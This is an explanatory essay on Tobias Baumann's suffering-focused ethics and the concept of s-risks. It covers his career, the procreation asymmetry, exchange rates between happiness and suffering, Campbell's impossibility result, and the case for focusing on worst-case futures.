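# Tobias Baumann's suffering-focused ethics and what it implies for priorities in AI

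## Who Tobias Baumann is and the ideas he starts from

Tobias Baumann is a researcher who works on preventing severe suffering in the long-term future. In 2020 he and the writer Magnus Vinding founded the Center for Reducing Suffering, a small non-profit, and in 2022 he published *Avoiding the Worst: How to Prevent a Moral Catastrophe*. The book introduces s-risks, which are risks of suffering on a scale far beyond anything that has existed on Earth. Baumann holds a form of suffering-focused ethics, a family of views that give foremost priority to preventing suffering, especially severe suffering. His work covers artificial intelligence as one of the technologies that could make suffering on that scale possible.

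### Career and main works

According to the notes to Sentientism's December 2023 podcast interview, *S-Risks with Tobias Baumann*, Baumann studied at Ulm University until 2016, earning a bachelor's in computer science and physics and a master's in mathematics. He then worked as a quantitative trader at Jane Street Capital and did research at University College London on cooperative AI, the study of how learning systems can cooperate when each would gain by not cooperating.

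Baumann was interested in ethics before he held these jobs. As a teenager he came across arguments about animals online, and he became vegetarian at about 17 or 18 and vegan a few years later. He also read the philosopher Peter Singer's case against speciesism, the practice of giving a being's interests less weight because of its species. Later he got involved with German-speaking groups in effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to look for the most effective ways to help others. The groups he knew gave more weight to suffering than was usual in the movement.

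He writes mostly essays. He published an introduction to s-risks in 2017 and a classification of them in 2018. With David Althaus of the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group with similar concerns, he wrote about how to keep malevolent people out of power. He has also worked on space governance, electoral reform and the political representation of future generations. According to the *Center for Reducing Suffering* entry on the EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site, his organisation was founded in 2020 and his book was announced on 26 October 2022.

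In that announcement, Baumann said he wrote the book because he felt that effective altruists somewhat neglected s-risks and because no single comprehensive introduction existed. He wrote mainly for people in the movement who already cared about the long-term future. A year later, in the Sentientism interview, he called himself "just a random guy on the internet" and took the fact that he had still written the first book on s-risks as a sign of how few people work on them.

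*Avoiding the Worst* has three parts, and none of its chapter titles mentions AI. The first part explains what s-risks are and sorts them into types. The second is about whether to focus on them. Baumann gives separate chapters to whether to focus on the long-term future, on reducing suffering, and on worst-case outcomes, followed by a chapter on cognitive biases. The third part covers what people can do, with chapters on risk factors, moral advocacy, better politics, emerging technologies and long-term impact.

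The layout of the second part shows where a reader might stop agreeing. Someone can accept that the distant future matters enormously and still think the priority should be to secure a happy future rather than avert a terrible one. Baumann does not require readers to accept the chapter on suffering, though. In *Review of the book*, a 2023 journal review, Mat Rozas reports Baumann's further argument that even total utilitarians, who want the largest possible surplus of happiness over suffering, have reason to worry about s-risks.

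The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Team* page still listed Baumann in July 2026. The organisation is tiny. When the Center for Reducing Suffering (2025) appealed to donors, it had a team of seven and a planned budget of at least $200,000. A reader asked how that budget could pay seven people, and Baumann answered that many worked part-time, making the team equivalent to about five full-time posts, and that he did not need a regular salary. By December 2026 the team was equivalent to about three full-time posts. Posts that appear alongside the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Essay contest* announcement describe a campaign to raise $100,000 by March 2027 and hire one or two researchers in AI or space governance.

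His statements about ethics date from 2017 to December 2023. Little is on record after that except the remark about salaries and a public end-of-year call, apparently in late 2025, where he and Vinding took questions. The Center for Reducing Suffering's notice *Meet CRS Event Recording* mentions the call. The Center's 2026 posts on AI and space give the organisation's position, so they are weak evidence of whether Baumann himself has changed his mind.

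### Impartiality between beings and between times

Baumann opens the introduction to *Avoiding the Worst* with values he asks the reader to grant. "Suffering matters equally irrespective of who experiences it", he writes, and he applies this to all sentient beings, including nonhuman animals. He also holds that suffering matters equally regardless of when it happens. When a forum commenter remarked that he needed no persuading to care about animals, insects or machines, Baumann quoted this passage and said the book starts from the same view.

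Baumann treats sentience, the capacity to have experiences such as pain, as the only criterion for moral standing. In the Sentientism interview he called distinctions of species, family and nation fairly arbitrary philosophically, and said he did not find the arguments for giving moral standing to all living things or to ecosystems very convincing. In his view, wild animals matter as much as farmed animals or pets. He extends the same concern to any computer systems that can have experiences, and he thinks such artificial sentience is likely to be possible, at least in principle.

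Insects are a harder case, and Baumann's treatment of them is typical of how he reasons. He does not claim to care emotionally about fruit flies, and his argument does not depend on sympathy. He argues that their suffering could be important because there is some chance that they can suffer and there are a great many of them. He regards impartiality as the right aspiration, but admits that he would not seriously claim to be indifferent between his own well-being and that of a randomly chosen wild animal. He also says that an animal advocate may have good reason to talk only about farmed animals for now, but that this choice of message does not change which animals matter.

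The same impartiality applies to time. Baumann (2017) argued in his introductory essay that our living at a certain time does not give that time special ethical significance. In 2023 he asked why suffering in the year 2500 should matter more or less than suffering in the year 2000. He rejects discounting future suffering for its date alone, but he does allow one kind of discount, which gives a future being less weight in a decision the less likely it is to exist.

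A person can accept both kinds of impartiality without being suffering-focused, as a classical utilitarian can, who gives a unit of happiness as much weight as a unit of suffering. Impartiality also leaves open whether it is good to bring new happy beings into existence. The procreation asymmetry is the separate claim that there is strong reason not to create a miserable life but no comparable reason to create a happy one, and it needs its own defence.

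### Why the long-term future comes in

Longtermism is the view that the value of our actions depends mostly on their effects on the very long-run future. It requires both equal concern for future beings and the premise that there could be very many of them, since equal concern for a handful of people in the year 2500 would hardly change anyone's priorities. Baumann's version, as he gave it in 2023, needs only a small probability that humanity expands into space or acquires the technology to create very large populations. As an illustration with invented figures, a one per cent chance that the future will hold a million times as many beings as are alive today would by itself make the expected number of future beings ten thousand times the present number.

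Baumann also assumes that people today can affect how those beings fare, though he is cautious about this. He said in the interview that uncertainty about the far future, and about our ability to influence it, complicates matters. Although he is a longtermist, he wrote in a footnote to the 2017 essay that he did not think the far future was many orders of magnitude more important than the present. If the stakes were simply proportional to the number of possible beings, the difference would be enormous, so he must think something else greatly reduces it, presumably how little anyone can predict or steer the future.

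### What counts as an s-risk

The plainest example starts from factory farming, which causes immense suffering even though hardly anyone involved wants animals to suffer. Crowded, miserable conditions are the cheapest way to meet the demand for meat. Baumann concludes in the 2017 essay that technological capacity and indifference are already enough to produce a moral catastrophe, even without malice. If people settled other planets and farmed animals this way there, or replaced factory farming with a more advanced industry that treated its animals no better, the same causes would produce more victims with every new settlement.

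In *A typology of s-risks*, Baumann (2018, updated 2022) counts something as an s-risk only if it would involve suffering several orders of magnitude greater than current suffering. Factory farming on Earth therefore does not qualify. A thousand planets with farms like Earth's would multiply today's farmed-animal suffering by three orders of magnitude. Whether that is enough depends on whether "current suffering" includes the suffering of wild animals, which, as Baumann stresses, are the vast majority of sentient beings on Earth. If it does, it would take many more planets to reach the threshold.

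He calls s-risks of this kind incidental, because the suffering is a by-product of something else people want. Agential s-risks come from someone's intention to cause harm, and natural ones arise without any powerful agent, for instance if wild animals or something like them suffer on many planets. The category depends on the cause, so wild-animal suffering that spread through the cosmos by itself would be natural, but it would be incidental if humans spread it to other planets while making them habitable.

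An s-risk is also different from an existential risk, which is a risk that humanity goes extinct or otherwise permanently fails to develop its potential. The two can overlap, as in a lasting tyranny full of tortured subjects. But a quick and painless extinction would involve no astronomical suffering, and a civilisation could flourish by its own standards while mistreating animals on thousands of worlds. Some dystopias are not s-risks either, because a grim society confined to one planet might fall far short of the necessary scale.

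Rozas, who admires the book, has two objections to the definition, one of which concerns its threshold. There is no clear point at which a bad future becomes astronomically bad, and Rozas thinks it too restrictive to exclude the rise of industrial animal farming, preferring to define s-risks as possible futures with "substantial amounts of suffering". Baumann had conceded part of this two years before the book came out. In *AMA*, a question-and-answer session on the EA Forum on 6 September 2020, Baumann (2020) agreed that s-risks can differ in severity by many orders of magnitude and that a definition with a cut-off tends to hide this. He saw no clear solution, but suggested that it might be better to talk about reducing future suffering or preventing worst-case outcomes. Rozas's definition has its own problem, since "substantial" would seem to cover an ordinary war or famine, and the term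 "s-risk" would then no longer identify anything unusual about the future.

The other objection concerns total suffering. Rozas imagines an enormous population spread across the universe whose members all have wonderful lives, apart from a few minutes of very mild discomfort each. Their combined discomfort would be astronomical, so the definition makes this happy future a serious s-risk. This objection to the wording seems right, but it does less to undermine the priority Baumann wants to defend. He wrote in 2017 that he focuses on s-risks because he believes reducing *severe* suffering is morally most urgent. Adding "severe" to the definition would deal with Rozas's case, but it would also require deciding where severe suffering begins.

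### Suffering-focused ethics and negative utilitarianism

Knutsson and Vinding, in a general introduction to suffering-focused ethics, say that whether a view is suffering-focused is a matter of degree. Some of these views judge actions only by their consequences. Others combine a duty to minimise suffering with rights that protect life and autonomy, or with virtues such as patience and consideration for others. Still others apply the priority on reducing suffering mainly to politics and leave people freer in their private lives. Ohlsson, one of the philosophers they discuss, proposed in 1979 an absolute rule against benefiting people whose lives are already acceptable when doing so would mean someone else's death or unbearable suffering.

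Negative utilitarianism is the strict form of suffering-focused ethics, on which the only moral aim is to minimise total suffering. Knutsson and Vinding call it "strong", and they reserve "weak" for views on which happiness also matters but reducing suffering generally matters more. If a person whose life is free of problems could have an hour of intense joy without making anyone worse off, a negative utilitarian would see no moral reason to provide it unless it would also reduce suffering somewhere. On a weak view there is some reason to provide it, but helping a person in agony is a much higher priority.

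Baumann said in the 2020 session that people in the effective altruism movement commonly mistake suffering-focused ethics for pure negative utilitarianism. He said that most suffering-focused views are less extreme and fit widely shared moral intuitions far better. In 2023 he said that he broadly subscribes to the view that suffering should be our primary moral priority, but that he "wouldn't necessarily go so far" as to say that only suffering matters. By his own description, then, he is not a negative utilitarian. The definition of suffering-focused ethics also doesn't commit him to lexical priority, the claim that some suffering is so bad that no amount of happiness can outweigh it.

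### How he came to the view

Someone in the 2020 session asked Baumann for his personal story and the arguments that had convinced him most. He said he had met arguments for suffering-focused ethics from the start through the Effective Altruism Foundation and the Foundational Research Institute, two organisations of German-speaking effective altruists, and that the view "intuitively resonated" with him. He did not really know why, and noted that there is little research on what makes people suffering-focused. He could not point to any specific argument or thought experiment, but said he had been inspired by Brian Tomasik's essays, the work of Simon Knutsson and of Magnus Vinding, and the Center on Long-Term Risk's *The Case for Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2016).

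The last of these does not depend on a decisive argument, which may help explain why he has none to offer. It sets out four intuitions: that making existing beings happy matters more than creating new happy ones, that nothing can counterbalance torture-level suffering, that happiness consists in the absence of suffering, and that values other than reducing suffering have diminishing returns. The Center on Long-Term Risk says that not all four will appeal to everyone, but that any one of them can support making suffering a moral priority.

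All three writers Baumann named now have roles at his organisation, Vinding as co-founder, Tomasik as an adviser and Knutsson as a part-time contributor. Because they have been reading and influencing one another, their agreement with him adds little independent support for the view. It does not count against the view either. Someone who grew up among classical utilitarians would have been influenced in a similar way, and the arguments have to be judged separately from how anyone came across them.

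Another participant asked what evidence or experience could change his mind. Baumann guessed that certain experiences, particularly severe suffering but also very intense bliss, could shift his views significantly, though he was unsure whether he would regard the change as the result of reflection or as a bias. He thought it plausible that people who have suffered severely tend to care more about suffering afterwards, but added that he was a data point to the contrary, having been lucky enough never to suffer severely himself.

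## What he holds about suffering, happiness and creating new lives

Baumann usually states his priority as a comparison. In the Sentientism interview of December 2023, he said that creating more happy beings, or making someone already well off happier, did not seem "morally urgent" to him compared with relieving the suffering of people who are worse off. He also found preferences, dignity and agency relatively abstract, and perhaps less important, compared with severe suffering, though he did not dismiss them as nonsense.

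Baumann needs separate arguments for helping the badly off before the well off and for helping existing beings before creating happy ones. Prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, can explain why making a happy person happier is less urgent than helping someone badly off. Suppose, for illustration, that the moral value of a life is the square root of its well-being. Raising someone from 1 to 4 then adds 1 unit of moral value, while raising someone from 100 to 103 adds about 0.15. But creating a new person with a well-being of 100 adds 10 units, so a prioritarian who used this formula would see a good deal of value in creating happy people, and Baumann needs some other reason to give doing so a low priority.

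### The procreation asymmetry

The procreation asymmetry would supply one. Campbell (2026), in *Improving Lives and Avoiding Harm*, a working paper from Sweden's Institute for Futures Studies, states it as the view that, other things being equal, it is impermissible to create a miserable person but permissible not to create a happy one. The philosopher Jan Narveson summed up the idea in 1973 by saying that we are "in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". Most people think a couple should not conceive if they know that any child of theirs would live in constant agony. Many also think the couple would do nothing wrong by staying childless, even if they knew the child would have a wonderful life.

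Some philosophers state the asymmetry in terms of value instead of permission, and say that bad lives make the world worse but good lives do not make it better. This claim is stronger, since someone could believe that happy lives improve the world without thinking that anyone has a duty to create them.

It is not clear whether Baumann accepts the asymmetry in either form. In *Arguments for and against a focus on s-risks* (2020), he notes that accepting it, or just finding it more credible than any rival view of population ethics, could lead a longtermist to focus on s-risks. He can say this without accepting the asymmetry himself. In a podcast interview, Sentience Institute's *Tobias Baumann of the Center for Reducing Suffering on moral circle expansion* (2021), he said he "obviously" agreed that preventing suffering, particularly extreme suffering, should be the top priority. He then named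 the asymmetry as one of several ways to turn that priority into a theory, along with prioritarianism and tranquilism, on which happiness matters only to the extent that a being craves it. He did not choose between them, and added that Vinding was more of an expert on these questions.

His 2023 remark about creating happy beings comes closest to endorsing the asymmetry. But someone can think creating happy beings is not urgent and still think it has some value, so the remark also fits a weaker view. Rozas summarises the suffering-focused ethics in *Avoiding the Worst* as a priority for preventing bad things over promoting good ones, which does not entail the asymmetry either. At most, these statements suggest that Baumann is sympathetic to the asymmetry and thinks his case does not need it.

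In the Sentience Institute interview he also suggested that vegans tend to follow the asymmetry in practice. They generally welcome the reduction in farmed animals that veganism causes, and they do not campaign for new farms full of happy animals. This is fairly weak evidence, since a classical utilitarian who thinks farmed animals have miserable lives would also welcome fewer of them, and many vegans would oppose even a happy farm because they object to using or killing animals at all.

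### Exchange rates and lexical priority

The asymmetry concerns who comes into existence. How to weigh happiness against suffering in lives that exist anyway is a separate question. The simplest answer is a finite exchange rate, in which one unit of suffering counts as much as *k* units of happiness. An outcome is then good on balance when it contains more than *k* times as much happiness as suffering. A classical utilitarian sets *k* at 1. Someone who sets it at 1,000 gives suffering great weight but will still accept one unit of it in return for 1,001 units of happiness.

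Lexical priority replaces the exchange rate with a ranking that works like alphabetical order, where a word beginning with A comes before a word beginning with B whatever letters follow. Someone who gives lexical priority to preventing torture compares two futures by how much torture they contain, and considers happiness only to break a tie.

A common worry about lexical views is that they need a sudden jump. If some amount of bliss can make up for a minute of agony but no amount can make up for a day, then one extra second somewhere in between seems to make the amount required infinite. Baumann said in the 2020 question session that lexicality can be "multi-dimensional" and need not involve abrupt breaks. He gave no formula, but one is easy to construct. Suppose that *t* hours of agony require 1,000 × *t*/(12 − *t*) years of bliss, and that from twelve hours on no amount is enough. One minute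 then requires about a year and five months, six hours require 1,000 years, and a minute short of twelve hours requires 719,000 years. The amount rises smoothly, though a critic can still ask why the boundary should lie at twelve hours.

It also matters whose happiness and suffering are at stake. A runner who accepts an hour of pain for the joy of finishing a marathon makes a trade within one life, but when a crowd enjoys watching someone in pain, the victim gets nothing out of it. Baumann cited the common intuition that one person's pleasure cannot outweigh another's pain. Someone who shares it might use a modest exchange rate for their own life but refuse to impose it on others. Creating a new being is an awkward case because the happiness and suffering belong to the same life, but nobody can ask the being in advance whether it accepts the trade.

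### The poll about drowning in lava

In 2020, members of a Facebook group for effective altruists voted in a poll on how much extreme happiness would make up for one day of drowning in lava. Baumann and Vinding both chose the most popular answer, that no amount would. Sebastian Schwiecker, a participant in the question session, found this extremely strange and asked Baumann about it.

Baumann replied that the poll was about how he would make the trade for himself. The abstract prospect of bliss does not evoke a very strong desire in him, certainly not one strong enough to make him accept a day in lava, however long the bliss lasted. He allowed that other people's psychology may be different. He also thought he would not have said "no amount can compensate" if the question had been about one minute in lava.

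His explanation suggests a milder view than lexical priority. He told Schwiecker that he sympathised with the view that happiness matters mostly in so far as an existing being desires it. If a person's desire for bliss has a limit, so does the amount of suffering that person will accept to get it. Suppose that any quantity of bliss has a value of at most 100 to Baumann and that each minute in lava has a disvalue of 50. He would accept a minute if the bliss were long enough, but he would always refuse a day, which has a disvalue of 72,000. He could still accept a one-in-a-thousand chance of that day, because its expected disvalue is only 72.

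A lexical view that uses ordinary expected values does not allow this. If a day in lava is infinitely bad, even a tiny chance of it is infinitely bad too. According to Schwiecker, some commenters on the poll reasoned this way, refusing even a one-in-a-googol chance (1 in 10^100) of a single minute in lava. Baumann mentioned lexicality as a possible view, but his answer about himself does not require it.

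Schwiecker also argued that people often trade suffering for happiness, for instance when they drink despite expecting a hangover or stay up late to finish a series. One possible reply is that they are avoiding other suffering, such as boredom or cravings. Jonas Vollmer, another participant, pointed out that this explanation is possible but hasn't been shown to be right, and Schwiecker added that many people drink when they are already in a good mood. Vinding gave the better reply that a hangover is mild and the drinker accepts it, so the trade reveals little about agony that a person finds unbearable and can no longer consent to.

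Vinding also cited a small online survey by Brian Tomasik, who asked people how many extra years of happy life would persuade them to burn in flames for one minute. More than 40 per cent said that no number would. Vinding called the survey unrepresentative and imperfect, but it suggests that refusals like Baumann's extend beyond a few effective altruists. Many respondents were stricter than Baumann, who expected that he would consider a trade at one minute.

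### Where he stops short of negative utilitarianism

Negative utilitarians would also refuse the day in lava, but they differ from other suffering-focused thinkers on less extreme questions. The table assumes versions of the other two views in which happiness has some value of its own.

| Question | Negative utilitarianism | Lexical priority for severe suffering | High but finite exchange rate |
|---|---|---|---|
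| Is there a reason to make a contented person happier? | Only if it reduces suffering | Yes | Yes |
| Can enough happiness outweigh a headache? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Can enough happiness outweigh a day of agony? | No | No | Yes |

Negative utilitarianism also implies that there is no reason to create happy beings for their own sake, since it gives their happiness no value. Someone who holds a lexical view, or who accepts a finite exchange rate between suffering and happiness, can either accept or reject the procreation asymmetry.

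Baumann's general statements fit the last column best. He does not say that only suffering matters, and he told Schwiecker that a finite but relatively high "trade ratio" can be enough to justify a focus on s-risks. In his 2020 essay, he endorsed a moderate version of the suffering focus and rejected a strong one. He noted that many moderate views accept that happiness can outweigh suffering in principle, which leaves the question of how much happiness that takes.

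He did not answer that question with a number, and he thinks the matter is more complicated than putting numbers on happiness and suffering. This is reasonable, but it makes his position hard to test. Exchange rates of 100 and a million are both high, but a future with a thousand units of happiness for every unit of suffering would be very good at a rate of 100 and terrible at a rate of a million.

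### Vollmer's objection

On some suffering-focused views, severe suffering outweighs any amount of happiness. Vollmer thought this would mean that most happy people alive today would be better off dead, because they have a small chance of suffering severely later in life. He thought supporters of these views do not take this consequence seriously enough. He found it highly implausible, and said it led him to put more credence in views that don't imply it.

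The objection clearly works against lexical views that multiply badness by probability. How well it works against a finite exchange rate depends on the rate. Suppose someone can expect fifty more happy years, with a one per cent chance of a year of agony. The expected agony is a hundredth of a year, so continuing to live is worthwhile unless a year of agony counts for more than 5,000 happy years. A suffering-focused person could easily choose a lower rate, but the phrase "relatively high" doesn't rule out a higher one.

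Baumann conceded that some suffering-focused views do have this implication, and he mostly agreed that it is a problem, at least when people take those views to extremes. His reply was that the whole family does not share it. He listed several alternatives without adopting any of them:

- a view based on preferences, which can count a person's wish to go on living;
- a view that values happiness but accepts the procreation asymmetry, so that a life above some threshold of welfare is acceptable even if it contains some severe suffering;
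- a prioritarian or egalitarian view that applies only to trade-offs between people.

He thought views like these were fairly common among philosophers, and that suffering-focused effective altruists had given a misleading impression by often promoting other versions. He also admitted that people might find the alternatives unattractive for other reasons.

Another commenter replied to Vollmer that a death causes grief and prevents the person from helping others. Vollmer responded with the example of a happy, well-read hermit on an island, whose death would affect nobody else. He still thought the hermit would probably want to live unless the expected suffering was quite significant. His reply seems right, because his objection is about what is good for the hermit, which can't be settled by effects on others.

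Vinding argued that the usual alternative, on which only welfare matters and happiness and suffering count equally, has a similar problem. It implies that a person whose expected future welfare is just below zero should painlessly end their life, even if they badly want to finish some project. The hermit case is therefore a reason to give weight to what people want, but little reason to weigh happiness and suffering equally.

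### MacAskill and Chappell against the asymmetry

The longtermist philosopher William MacAskill argues against the asymmetry in his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*. He thinks any argument that creating a life of suffering is bad would also be a good argument that creating a flourishing life is good. This is too strong as stated, because a defender can say that suffering is a problem for the being who suffers, while the absence of pleasure is a problem for nobody if nobody exists to miss it. MacAskill can fairly reply that this is close to restating the asymmetry, but it does give a reason against creating misery that is not also a reason for creating joy.

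He also asks readers to picture happy children who go on to live full and loving lives, and to ask themselves whether the world is at least a little better because they exist. Most people will probably say yes. But the children in the example are already alive, and most defenders of the asymmetry agree that it is good for existing people's lives to go well. The intuition would be better evidence if it were just as strong for children who did not yet exist.

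*Rethinking the Asymmetry*, a 2017 paper by the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell, describes a case that avoids this difficulty. A colony of flourishing people will come into existence in a distant and otherwise unreachable realm unless you pluck and eat a particular apple. Chappell thinks you clearly have a good reason to leave the apple alone. He suspects that people normally feel no pressure to create happy lives because raising a child takes so much effort, whereas letting the colony come into existence takes none.

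The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to Chappell’s “Rethinking the Asymmetry”* asks whether the colonists' lives contain suffering, loss and death, as even the best real lives do. If they do, plucking the apple prevents those harms and deprives nobody. If their lives are flawless, the case has little relevance to decisions about real people. But the asymmetry is a claim about all good lives, including flawless ones, so a case about flawless lives is a fair test of it. The Center also suggests that people approve of creating wonderful lives because they imagine how those lives would benefit others, but nobody else can benefit from an unreachable colony.

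The Center's stronger point is that even if creating wonderful lives is good, the same resources could go towards preventing extreme suffering, and Chappell gives no argument that creating such lives can justify neglecting that suffering. This is closer to Baumann's claim about urgency, which he could still make if he accepted Chappell's verdict on the apple.

Surveys are poor evidence for either side of the dispute because the answers vary so much with the wording of the question. In the 2022 study *Population ethical intuitions*, Caviola and colleagues found that people rated creating a happy person about as positively as they rated creating an unhappy person negatively. But participants also thought, on average, that a population needed at least three happy people for every unhappy one to be better than no population. In a pilot study that asked about pushing a button to create a new world,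 the median answer was 100 to 1.

### Campbell's impossibility result

People who find the asymmetry compelling still need a theory that explains it. The usual explanation is that creating a miserable person harms that person, while failing to create a happy person harms no one. Campbell calls theories built on this idea harm-avoidance theories. In the cases they cover, an act is always permissible if it leaves nobody worse off than they could have been and gives nobody a bad life they could have avoided by never existing.

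The simplest such theory tells people to minimise total harm, and it goes wrong in a case that Campbell takes from the philosopher Jacob Ross. Anne can have a well-being of 1 while Bob never exists, or both can have 10, or Bob can have 1,000 while Anne has −2,000. If a person's harm is the gap between what they get and the best they could have had, the options involve 9, 990 and 2,010 units of harm. The theory therefore demands that Anne get 1 and Bob never exist, although giving both of them 10 would be better for Anne and would give Bob a good life. Michael McDermott and Joe Horton have devised subtler theories that avoid this demand. Campbell shows that both allow someone to create only a bad life when they could have created only good ones, and then proves that no harm-avoidance theory can escape trouble altogether. The proof uses a choice like this one:

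| | Ella | A very large group |
|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | −9 | Never exist |
| Option 2 | 1 | 1 each |
| Option 3 | −10 | 1,000 each |

Suppose that only Options 1 and 3 are available. Option 1 harms nobody, since Ella would be worse off under Option 3 and the group never exists, so it is permissible and nobody has to choose Option 3. Adding Option 2 should not create a duty to choose Option 3, which is even worse for Ella than Option 1. So unless every choice is wrong, Option 1 or Option 2 must be permissible. But Option 1 creates only misery when everyone could have a good life, which seems clearly wrong. Under Option 2, each member of the group loses 999 units, which must also be wrong if the group and the loss are large enough. Each of these steps is plausible, but they contradict one another.

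Campbell thinks the problem extends beyond harm-avoidance theories to the asymmetry itself. If nobody is required to create happy people, it is hard to see how anyone could be required to make Ella's life worse to create them, and the contradiction follows from little more than that.

Someone with Baumann's priorities may feel that Option 2 is obviously right, since it is the only option in which nobody has a miserable life. They must then deny that Option 2 could ever be wrong, however many well-off people lose out and however much they lose. Campbell considers a similar defence, which holds that preventing harm to people who will exist anyway always takes priority over preventing losses to extra people with good lives. He replies with a case in which Josie can exist alone with a welfare of 100, have 101 alongside many people at 1, or have 99 alongside many people at 99. The defence requires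 choosing the second outcome to spare Josie a loss of two units, which Campbell finds clearly wrong.

Nobody in Josie's case is miserable, so the reply does not count against giving priority to preventing misery. But that priority would have to hold no matter how large the group was or how slightly Ella's life fell below zero. This would give lexical priority to preventing suffering even when it is not severe, which is much more than Baumann has defended.

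A finite exchange rate without the asymmetry avoids the contradiction. If the group is large enough, Option 3 is best whether or not Option 2 is available. But someone choosing between Options 1 and 3 must then make Ella's miserable life worse to create happy strangers, and many people are drawn to suffering-focused ethics because they object to this sort of trade. Baumann's statements from 2020 to 2023 leave open which of these drawbacks he would accept.

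## How the ethics leads to a concern with the worst AI futures

Someone who gives priority to preventing suffering could spend their career on pain relief in hospitals or on the welfare of farmed animals. In his 2020 essay, Baumann gets from this priority to s-risks by adding two more premises, longtermism and worst-case focus. Worst-case focus is his name for the claim that preventing especially bad outcomes reduces expected future suffering most. He treats all three premises as matters of degree, so a person who partly accepts them should give s-risks part of their attention.

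### Longtermism and the focus on suffering

Baumann's main reason for longtermism is that future beings matter as much as present ones and will probably vastly outnumber them. The most serious objection is that people today may have little influence over how those beings fare. Later generations can undo most of what we do, they may be better placed to solve their own problems, and a large future depends on the decisions of a vast number of individuals. Baumann notes that this last point might exactly cancel the larger stakes. If the future holds a million times as many beings as the present and everyone has an equal share in shaping it, the stakes are a million times larger but our share of the influence is about a millionth.

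He doubts that influence is so equal, because we can affect our successors but they can't affect us. He adds that anyone who sees no good way to help the far future now can invest money for use when better opportunities arise. This reply is open to the same objection, since later trustees can spend the money on something else. As a middle ground, he suggests trying to improve civilisation one or two centuries from now, in the hope that the benefits last.

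The premise about suffering is partly moral and partly factual. If a moral catastrophe is likely, even people with quite ordinary values should prioritize preventing it, but if the future will contain hardly any suffering, only strongly suffering-focused people should. Optimists can point out that better technology makes it easier to get what we want without hurting anyone, that few people want to cause harm, and that the world has improved on many measures. Baumann considers this weak evidence, partly because factory farming has grown rapidly in recent decades. Cultured meat may make factory farming obsolete within a century, but he still thinks it is a bad sign that it happened. He concludes that the focus on suffering is "at least a plausible moral and empirical view".

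Someone who accepts the procreation asymmetry can reach a similar conclusion without weighing happiness against suffering. Suppose one project would bring a trillion extra happy people into existence in the distant future, and another would prevent a million miserable lives. A classical utilitarian would probably choose the first project, but someone who accepts the asymmetry would choose the second, however many happy people the first would create. Since nearly everyone who could live in the distant future does not exist yet, a longtermist with this view will care mostly about preventing misery. This can lead to a focus on s-risks, as Baumann notes, but it doesn't have to, because the longtermist must still choose between preventing moderate misery in likely futures and extreme misery in unlikely ones.

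### Three possible futures

Baumann explains that choice with a simple model of three futures. In the best one, technology and better morals have ended severe suffering. In the middle one, suffering continues at roughly today's level, with factory farms or something like them and with wild animals no better off. In the worst one, an s-risk has come about. Worst-case focus is the claim that preventing the worst future matters most, even though it is less likely, because the gap between it and the middle one is so much greater than the gap between the middle one and the best.

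Baumann gives no figures, but suppose, for illustration, that the best future contains no suffering, the middle one 1 unit and the worst 1,000,000 units.

| Shift in probability | Expected suffering prevented |
|---|---|
| 1 percentage point from the middle future to the best | 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 units |
| 0.001 percentage points from the worst future to the middle | 0.00001 × 999,999 ≈ 10 units |

The change that is a thousand times smaller prevents a thousand times as much suffering. Baumann thinks people tend to intuitively favor the larger change, because cutting suffering from 10 units to none feels more worthwhile than cutting it from 100 to 90, even though both prevent 10 units.

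The table assumes that people can bring about both changes. Baumann concedes that s-risks may be far less tractable than smaller-scale suffering, meaning that the same effort would make much less progress. With these numbers, work on the worst future would still be better as long as it shifted the probability by at least a millionth of a percentage point. But nobody can measure shifts that small, so the calculation can't show whether a particular project is worth doing.

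The model also leaves out futures between today's level of suffering and a million times that level. If a future with 1,000 units had a 10 per cent chance and the worst one had a 0.001 per cent chance, the intermediate future would account for 100 units of expected suffering and the worst one for 10.

In *Is most expected suffering due to worst-case outcomes?* (2021), Baumann suggests that the amount of future suffering may be the product of many independent factors, such as what powerful groups value and how well they cooperate. Multiplying many factors gives a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the amount follows a bell curve. The share of expected suffering in the worst outcomes then depends on σ, the standard deviation of that logarithm. By the standard formula, the worst 1 per cent of outcomes contain about 9 per cent of expected suffering if σ is 1, 37 per cent if it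 is 2, and 75 per cent if it is 3.

Baumann leaves the size of σ open, but he thinks it is unclear whether expected suffering in different possible states of the world spans more than about six orders of magnitude. If we take that range to cover six standard deviations, which would include all but about 0.3 per cent of outcomes, σ is 2.3 and the worst 1 per cent of outcomes contain almost exactly half of expected suffering. That is the threshold in one of his suggested tests for whether extreme outcomes dominate.

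Baumann's real-world comparisons are mixed too. A few very deadly wars account for a large share of war deaths, and natural disasters often follow a similar pattern, which supports concentrating on the worst cases. But police forces don't spend all their resources on the worst crimes, and it is not very clear that factory farming is by far the largest source of suffering today, given industrial fishing and insect farming. He concludes that a significant fraction of resources should go to the worst cases and the rest to other outcomes. In the September 2020 question session, he called the matter an open question.

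Even if the worst outcomes dominate, they may have little in common. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *On fat-tailed distributions and s-risks* illustrates this with word frequencies. In a collection of American English texts, just 135 words, or 0.27 per cent of the vocabulary, make up half of the text. An agenda for preventing 135 different kinds of catastrophe would still be very broad.

### Tiny probabilities and Rozas's criticism

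Rozas agrees with most of *Avoiding the Worst* and calls it groundbreaking, but thinks it overlooks the problem of fanaticism. If we always choose the action with the best expected value, then preventing a sufficiently terrible outcome becomes our top priority however small its probability, as long as it isn't zero. Rozas says that Baumann endorses this view and that most people find it very hard to accept. Rozas admits that there is no good alternative to expected value yet, but suggests that people who reject fanaticism can work on bad futures that are more likely and less severe.

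This overstates Baumann's overall position. In 2020 he had already warned against "falling victim to Pascalian reasoning", a reference to Pascal's argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward justifies betting on God. He also doesn't think the probability of an s-risk is minute. According to Rozas, he puts it at no less than one in a thousand, and people often insure themselves against risks of that size.

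The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Non-Negligible* argues that the probability of s-risks isn't tiny because they could come about in many independent ways. For example, if twenty unrelated dangers each had a 0.1 per cent chance of occurring, the chance of at least one occurring would be nearly 2 per cent. This is a good reason not to dismiss s-risks just because each scenario sounds far-fetched. But the figures for each danger are guesses, and the dangers would not be independent if most of them required humanity to settle space.

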